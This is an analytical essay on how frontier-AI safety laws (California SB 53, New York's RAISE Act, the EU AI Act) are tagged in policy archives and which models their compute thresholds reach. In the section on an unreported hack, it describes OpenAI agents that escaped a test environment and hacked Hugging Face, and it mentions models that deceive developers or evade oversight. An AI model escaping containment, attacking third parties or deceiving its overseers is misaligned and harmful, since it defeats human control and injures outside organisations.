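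Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and an archive will list it among the defunct documents.

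### How the laws look in the archives

AGORA's record for SB 53 lists 16 governance strategies and two incentives for compliance. Some of the strategies probably come from parts of the law that have little to do with catastrophe. For example, one section creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation.

SB 53's clause on models that evade control would probably get only AGORA's broad "safety" tag. Annotators would ignore the law's opening findings, which name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. This would make little difference to the tags because the operative definition covers the same three dangers.

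More seriously, a second editor has not yet checked the tags for either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A careful researcher would normally drop unvalidated records, but here that would remove two of the most important laws on the subject, both of which AGORA's own editors marked as especially important or interesting.

The MIT list of 24 risks would do better. Under its scoring rules, SB 53 should get a 3 for dangerous capabilities, since developers must set capability thresholds and describe their safeguards. It should also get a 3 for weapons and mass harm. A 3 for misaligned goals seems right, because developers must manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A coder who wanted more detailed procedures might score misaligned goals a 2.

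The RAISE Act and SB 1047 would probably get similar scores, so the scores would not distinguish a ban on risky deployments from a duty to publish a framework, or either of these from a bill that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also records whether each document mentions any of ten technical terms that define which systems it covers. These records could help a reader find laws on frontier models, but they would not show where a law sets its threshold or which models fall below it.

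### How much one law should weigh

Weighting the documents in a count could move SB 53 a long way up or down, depending on what the weight measures.

If a researcher weighted laws by the number of organisations they bind, SB 53 would count for very little. It applies to a handful of developers, while New York City's law on hiring tools applies to any employer in the city that uses one. Weighting by the number of people who use the affected systems would rank SB 53 far above the hiring law. Weighting by the size of the harm would raise SB 53 further, but the researcher would then need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much the law reduces that likelihood.

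Ranking the laws by penalty gives yet another order. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. SB 53 is weak by that measure, though penalties for several violations could add up, and a company may care more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

None of these weights is clearly right. A list of the relevant laws with their duties, penalties and dates is more useful than a weighted percentage, and it is practical because there are so few such laws.

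### Which models the laws reach

A tag does not show whether a law covers the models it was written for. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used under 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

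The conclusion depends on which operations each law counts. SB 53 counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anthropic's figure appears to be comparable. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage (backslashN, 2026). Most of the Claude models from 2026 therefore probably aren't "frontier models" under California law.

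Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. But SB 53's main duties concern a developer's frontier models. For a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report, and the law only encourages it to report incidents.

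The whistleblower rules cover more models because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model (a general model adaptable to many tasks), whether or not it passes the threshold. An employee who assesses safety at a frontier developer could therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of its smaller models. A tag applied to the whole document would not show this difference between two parts of the same law.

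The other laws count differently, and the difference matters. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. Now suppose the developer skips the reinforcement learning and spends those operations on having a larger model write training data.

- SB 53 does not mention the cost of generating data, so the total is probably 8 × 10^25 and the model escapes.
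- The version of the RAISE Act in AGORA covers the new model if the larger one is a frontier model, the smaller one has similar or equivalent capabilities, and training it cost more than $5 million in computing.
- The EU covers the model either way. Its total includes synthetic data, according to the AI Act's recitals, and the main run alone is eight times its threshold.

The EU can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, so its threshold is less rigid. The EU threshold probably covers many of the Claude models that California's law misses. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish has said a threshold of 10^25 would bring more Claude models under regulation. Anthropic has recommended that threshold since June 2026.

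### A hack that nobody had to report

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations.

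The text of the law suggests that a lower computing threshold might not have been enough to cover a hack that hurt nobody. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer counts without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

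The version of the RAISE Act in AGORA defines incidents more broadly. Its definition covers cases where a frontier model acts on its own without a user's request, if this is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The same hack might have been reportable under that wording if the model met the size and cost thresholds. The two laws would get the same yes-or-no tag for incident reporting.

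### Why a fixed threshold is hard to set

A threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

More efficient training has the opposite effect, because developers can reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations. A law could therefore cover a growing number of harmless models that used a lot of computing power, while missing a small, efficient one that can help design a pathogen. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed the bill, saying that it focused on a model's size instead of the risk from how people use it. Yet the law he signed a year later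 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as capability tests, and regulators would use the results to decide on safeguards. This is a good defence of having a threshold, since developers can estimate computing power before they start training. However, the filter would miss capable models below the threshold.

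Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

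SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise the Legislature. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definition by regulation, which would probably have been faster.

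### Which duties apply now

Tags don't record when duties take effect either, and in the EU the timing reverses the order that a count would suggest. Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements address bias, accuracy and human oversight in high-risk systems, such as hiring software and safety components in products. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU's 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

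The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine violations from August 2, 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the EU therefore has enforceable AI-specific rules on systemic risk, but its main rules on biased or unsafe high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year.

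A coder reading the Act would tag it for bias, safety and systemic risk without separating the requirements already in force from those that start later. The Act's bans on certain uses already apply, as does older EU law on discrimination and defective products. But because other requirements are delayed, the number of requirements on a subject is a poor guide to what companies have to do today.

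SB 53 has a similar gap because its section on CalCompute takes effect only if the state funds it, so any tags from that section may describe something that does not yet exist. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, which is more than a year away, although AGORA would classify the law as enacted.

### Whether so few laws are a sign of neglect

The small number of these laws could be read as neglect. States enacted dozens of laws on deepfakes in 2025 and two on frontier models. Congress has passed none on frontier models, although national security is mainly a federal responsibility. Even California's government considers its own rules inadequate. After a series of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November 2026 the state recommended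 mandatory safety standards, the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors, but these are still proposals.

But a small number is also to be expected, because one good statute can bind all the companies that build such models, and a second with the same duties mostly adds paperwork. SB 53 prevents some duplication by overriding any local rule from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting.

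Some commentators consider the narrow approach a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes this case for SB 53 but adds that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Both of these explanations predict a small number of laws, so the count can't show which is right. The laws' contents are better evidence, and they suggest neglect in the United States more than in the EU. A few statutes are enough only if they cover the most dangerous models and require developers to make them safer. California's law seems to miss several of the most capable models of 2026 and lets each developer set its own level of safety. The EU's rules apply at a lower threshold, require companies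 to reduce the risks, and carry much larger fines.

The share of the year's most capable models that fell under a binding safety duty would be more informative than the share of laws. Outsiders can't yet calculate the share of models with confidence for California, because AI companies usually don't disclose how much computing power went into each model.
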